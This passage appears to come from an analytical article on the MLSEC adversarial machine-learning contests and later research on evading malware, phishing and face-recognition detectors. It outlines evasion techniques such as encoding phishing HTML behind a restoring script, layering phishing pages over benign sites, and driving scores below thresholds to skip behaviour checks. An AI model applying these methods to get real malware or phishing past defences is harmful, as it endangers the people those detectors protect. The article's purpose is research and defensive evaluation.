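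The same question affects the best-known result of 2021. According to the announcement, attackers made almost 90,000 malware submissions and evaded the best detectors less than 0.2% of the time. Ceschin and Botacin list 162 evasions of their own detector, the best of the six, and the queries in their table add up to 86,860, which gives an evasion rate of 0.19%. But if those queries also count each model separately, each detector scanned only about 14,500 files, and the rate is about 1.1%.

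Neither rate measures how likely a skilled attacker is to succeed, though either would be impressive for a detector under deliberate attack. One contestant made 55,701 of the queries and got only 114 evasions, so one person's failures make up most of the total. The top contestants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 files past all six detectors. An attacker needs only one working file and can discard the failures. The 0.2% also can't be compared with PEberus's 23%, because the 23% leaves out every file that failed against all the models.

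### Balazs's case for layered detection

Balazs's main conclusion after the first contest was that antivirus products should combine signatures and machine learning with checks on what a program does when it runs. An attacker then has to get one file past several different kinds of detection.

In the 2019 contest, adding data to the end of a file fooled some of the models, but antivirus signatures caught most of these files because they still contained the original malware. Most antivirus products can also unpack common kinds of packed program, which most machine-learning detectors don't attempt. But a small change to the packing method can defeat the unpacker, and some antivirus engines missed malware with extra sections. Balazs suspected that these engines save time by checking simple properties, such as the number of sections, before they look for signatures.

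He conceded that attackers could still get past a layered product and that it would probably raise more false alarms. Suppose a product blocks a file if any of three detectors flags it, and each detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless files. If their mistakes are independent, the product blocks 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%, of harmless files. The designers of PEberus decided not to store harmless files for comparison, partly because doing so might have pushed them over the contest's 1% limit on false alarms.

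Later research suggests that the choice of detector still matters a great deal. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same data and tested them against automated attacks that insert or overwrite content in malware. They scored robustness from 0 to 1, based on how well detection held up as the attacks changed more of the file. Decision trees using EMBER features scored 0.80 and MalConv scored 0.18, although both scored 0.99 for accuracy on unaltered files. This fits the 2019 contest, where MalConv was the model most vulnerable to added random data. But none of these attacks hid the malware inside another program, which is how the 2020 winners got every file past an EMBER model, so the 0.80 score is weak evidence of how well a detector would resist attackers like them.

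Layering has another drawback that Balazs didn't mention. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector much like the one he recommended, with signatures first, then a tree model, then a model that classifies files by their behaviour. Observing a program's behaviour takes several seconds, so they used the tree model alone for the clear cases. The system accepted a file without running it if the tree model put the probability of malware at or below a small threshold *δ*, and blocked it if the probability was at least 1 − *δ*. Only the files in between went on to the behaviour check.

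This saved a lot of computing time and only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary files, but it made the system easier to evade. An attacker who could push a file's score below *δ* avoided the behaviour check. Attackers who knew more about the earlier layers did better. The researchers did not attack the behaviour model directly because they knew of no stable tools for doing so.

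## The phishing and face recognition contests, 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the organisers added a phishing track, in which contestants disguised phishing pages instead of malware. Balazs said in Microsoft's announcement that the new task was meant "to lower barriers to entry". Web pages are written in HTML, which anyone who has built a website can edit, and a mistake in it usually spoils the layout instead of crashing anything. In CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants* (2022), he again explained that "it is relatively easier to modify HTML".

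### The 2021 phishing task

CUJO AI made ten artificial phishing pages and the models that scored them. Contestants could change the HTML however they liked, as long as the page looked the same in a browser. The contest's site opened each altered page in Chrome and compared a screenshot of it with one of the original, and a single different pixel was enough to fail. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, was its estimate of the probability that the page was phishing, and a contestant evaded the model if the score fell below 0.1.

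The organisers thought a trick that fooled a model with one page would probably work with all ten, which would make a poor contest. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that they therefore built seven models of increasing difficulty. The first used its input features unchanged. The second limited some features to a fixed range, and each later model limited more. Suppose a model treats a large number of internal links as a sign of a harmless site. A contestant could hide 10,000 such links in a phishing page, but if the model counts anything above 50 as 50, the links beyond the first 50 have no effect.

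A page earned one point for each model it evaded, so the maximum score was 70 (10 pages × 7 models). Each query submitted one page to one model, so testing every page against every model took 70 queries. As in 2020, the number of queries decided ties.

Nine individuals or teams took part, and four scored 70. The winners used 320 queries, the next two teams 343 and 608, and the fourth 9,982. CUJO AI's testers had used about 5,000 to get a perfect score, even though they knew something about how the system worked. The last-placed contestant made 110,222 queries and scored three points.

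### Why hiding the page worked

The winners were Vladislav Tushkanov and Dmitry Evdokimov of the antivirus company Kaspersky. They encoded each phishing page so that its original text and HTML were unrecognisable, scattered the result among Bible verses, and added a script that restored the page when a browser opened it. The models read only the raw file and did not run the script, so they scored the Bible verses instead of the page a victim would see.

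Limiting the range of the features did little to prevent this, because ordinary prose doesn't produce extreme values. Kaspersky published the scores for an earlier version of the disguise, which already worked on nine of the ten pages. All nine received the same seven scores, between 0.02 and 0.087, so the phishing content evidently no longer affected the result.

Ryan Reeves, whom the organisers initially mistook for the winner of the 2020 malware contest, hid his pages inside a copy of Adobe's homepage. He came third on the leaderboard, but CUJO AI's official results list him second, perhaps because the team above him didn't publish its method.

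Reeves chose Adobe by going down a list of popular websites until he found one that all seven models accepted. The Kaspersky team similarly found that clean pages such as Wikipedia's scored well above 0.1 on four of the models. The threshold was therefore too strict for a real product, as it had been for the neural networks in the 2019 malware contest.

### 2022: the page as the browser builds it

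CUJO AI had known from the start that encoding might work. For 2022 it opened the pages as a browser would and extracted the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements a browser builds from the HTML. It trained some of its models on the DOM, where the hidden content appears decoded. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), the previous year's attempts no longer worked. There were eight models this time, so the maximum score was 80.

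Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) describe the change as contestants in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*. They first tried the 2021 trick, using a university library's page as cover, and scored 20 points. The trick still fooled two models on all ten pages, and two more gave scores of only about 0.2, but the other four gave scores between 0.43 and 0.99. Those four were probably the ones trained on the DOM, so CUJO AI's new method worked, but only for the models that used it.

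They then dropped the script that had hidden the phishing content and placed the phishing page on top of an ordinary one. The browser built both pages, so the DOM now contained a lot of harmless material, but the user saw only the phishing page. With the library page underneath, this method beat four of the eight models on every page, and none of the 80 scores was above 0.41. At a more usual threshold of 0.5, it would have beaten all eight.

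They also tried nine other websites as the bottom layer, and only Pinterest's page got the test page past every model. When they used it for all ten pages, 67 of the 80 scores were below 0.1 by their count. But four pages failed the appearance check, and they finished third with 46 points. They lost 21 points to the check and 13 to the models. A criminal wouldn't have this problem, since a victim is unlikely to notice that a few pixels have moved. Biagio Montaruli won the track and Tobia Righi came second.

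### The face recognition track

Adversa AI, an Israeli company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, prepared the face recognition track under its co-founder Eugene Neelou. Contestants had to alter photographs of ten celebrities so that a model mistook each one for each of the other nine, which made 90 images. They received up to one point per image, depending on how confident the model was in the wrong identity. Alexander Meinke won with 89.999912 points by pasting part of one face onto another and then adjusting small squares of pixels, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022). The call for contestants had promised points only for faces that looked identical to the original, but resemblance didn't count towards the final ranking. Jérôme Rony, whose images had the highest resemblance score, finished fourth. Adversa AI concluded that facial recognition "cannot resist evasion attacks",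 which is too much to conclude from one model and a contest that didn't penalise visibly pasted faces.

### What a query limit measures

In 2021 contestants could make unlimited queries, but four entries had perfect scores, so the number of queries decided their order. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson (a co-founder of the contest) and colleagues (2022) examined the organisers' records of who had submitted what and when. Reeves, working alone, finished on day 12. The two winners finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. The fourth team's 9,982 queries probably came from a program that needed little human effort. The number of queries alone is therefore a poor measure of how much time or expertise an attack takes.

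The paper says the winners spent eight times as long as Reeves. Two people working for 42 days makes 84 person-days, so seven times is closer, and even that is probably too high. The leader already had 70 points when the Kaspersky team started its entry, and nobody recorded how many hours anyone spent.

A query count does measure how much feedback an attack needs. This matters to criminals because real systems give them very little, whereas MLSEC contestants got an exact score for every query. The first layer of Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, blocks automated attempts, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. To test a page against the commercial phishing detector they studied, an attacker would have to subscribe to the product, open the page and wait to see whether it was blocklisted.

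Counting queries also changed how people attacked. The Kaspersky team had planned to submit many pages, train copies of the models on the outputs and practise on the copies. That would have taken too many queries to win, so they relied instead on what they knew about real phishing pages. They thought this "probably made the setting a bit more realistic".

In 2022 the organisers removed all rate limits and no longer counted queries in the results. They received 78,214 requests on the phishing track and 891,640 on the face recognition track. Together that is about five times the roughly 210,000 published for the 2021 phishing and malware tracks, if both years counted requests in the same way, though the closing post describes it as "orders of magnitude" more than before. The site became unstable, and the easiest remedy was to restart it. When the post was published, the organisers still didn't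 know exactly what had gone wrong.

The winner of the face recognition track made more queries than anyone else in that track, while the phishing winner did not. The scoring probably explains the difference, though the post does not include this explanation. A phishing page earned its point once it scored below 0.1, so further queries added nothing. A face could always score slightly higher, and Meinke spent hours on a gain of 0.0005%. Without a query count in the scoring, a contestant who understood the model got no credit for needing fewer attempts.

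### Balazs's part, and the end of the contest

Balazs helped run both contests, but it is unclear how much of the phishing task was his own work. Adversa AI's review credits the 2022 task to "CUJO AI led by Zoltan Balazs", while the call for contestants credits the company's researchers. Neither shows that he designed or trained the models. The closing post is unsigned but very probably his, because its author writes in the first person about maintaining the contest's server, and Balazs had built the original site. The author thanks Marton Bak for helping with the server.

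The post suggested that the malware tracks might return, and it mentioned improvements for the next year's face recognition track. However, the 2022 contest appears to have been the last, and the organisers don't seem to have explained why. The workload may have been one reason, since moving the site to new software that year had taken more energy than the author expected.

### Research on evading phishing detectors since 2022

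Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues later developed a more systematic attack in *Raze to the Ground* (2023). They went through the HTML features that phishing detectors commonly use and designed changes that affect them without altering how the page looks or works. A program then used the detector's score to choose among the changes, and needed only 30 queries to defeat the detectors in a published academic benchmark.

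*Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques* (Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo, April 2026) improved on this with search methods that are less likely to settle for the first change that helps. These methods cut the average detection rate from 80% to 5% on one set of pages and from 82% to 3% on another, with up to 70% fewer changes than competing attacks. In both studies, as in the contests, the attacker could see the detector's score.

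Real phishers seem to use much simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of the pages that a commercial screenshot-based detector couldn't classify confidently in July 2022 to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Most of the 100 used simple tricks, such as a blurred or cropped logo or a company name in a different style. The researchers couldn't rule out that someone had computed the changes with an algorithm, but doing so would hardly have been worth the effort.

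Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, asked how much effort an attacker needs to evade a phishing detector. They assigned a cost to each change to a page's features. A change that an attacker can make within a day, such as changing where links point, costs one unit, and a change that takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, costs four. A page's minimal evasion cost is the lowest total cost of changes that make the model accept it as legitimate.

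They tested four types of model on a public dataset of 11,055 websites. The models classified between 92.7% and 96.5% of unaltered sites correctly, but the median evasion cost was only 2 for all four. Most of the lowest-cost evasions relied on the same few features. Removing low-cost features helped only if none of the important ones remained. One set of eight features still had a median evasion cost of 2. Most of the features in that set are slow to change, but it also included the site's security certificate, which an attacker can get free within a day.

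Allagan and colleagues also prove that if a share *α* of detected pages can evade a model through one change at the lowest possible cost, then at least that share has a minimal evasion cost no higher than that cost. This is true almost by definition. They treat it as a limit that no choice of model can overcome, but *α* depends on the model, so a better model could have a smaller *α*. The matching medians are better evidence, although the researchers set the costs themselves and altered lists of features rather than working pages.

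Their argument fits the MLSEC results well. The contest's models classified a page only by its HTML, which a phisher controls completely and can change with almost no effort. Limiting the range of a feature, as CUJO AI did in 2021, doesn't make it any harder to change. After winning, the Kaspersky team similarly wrote that real products don't rely on HTML alone.

Detectors built on language models can also examine a page's logos and colours, so hiding the HTML should help an attacker less. There is little evidence on how well they resist evasion. Lo Re and colleagues cite PhishOracle, a tool that adds phishing features to legitimate pages. It greatly reduced detection by models built for phishing, but only partly evaded the language models. Language models have improved so quickly that this result is weak evidence about those of late 2026. Judging a page by its appearance also has weaknesses.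 In another study Lo Re and colleagues cite, altered logos that still convinced people fooled logo detectors up to 95% of the time.

Some phishing also gets past complete security systems. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that employees at five companies had recognised and reported over ten months. All of them had passed every layer of the companies' security. The collection doesn't show how many other messages those layers stopped.
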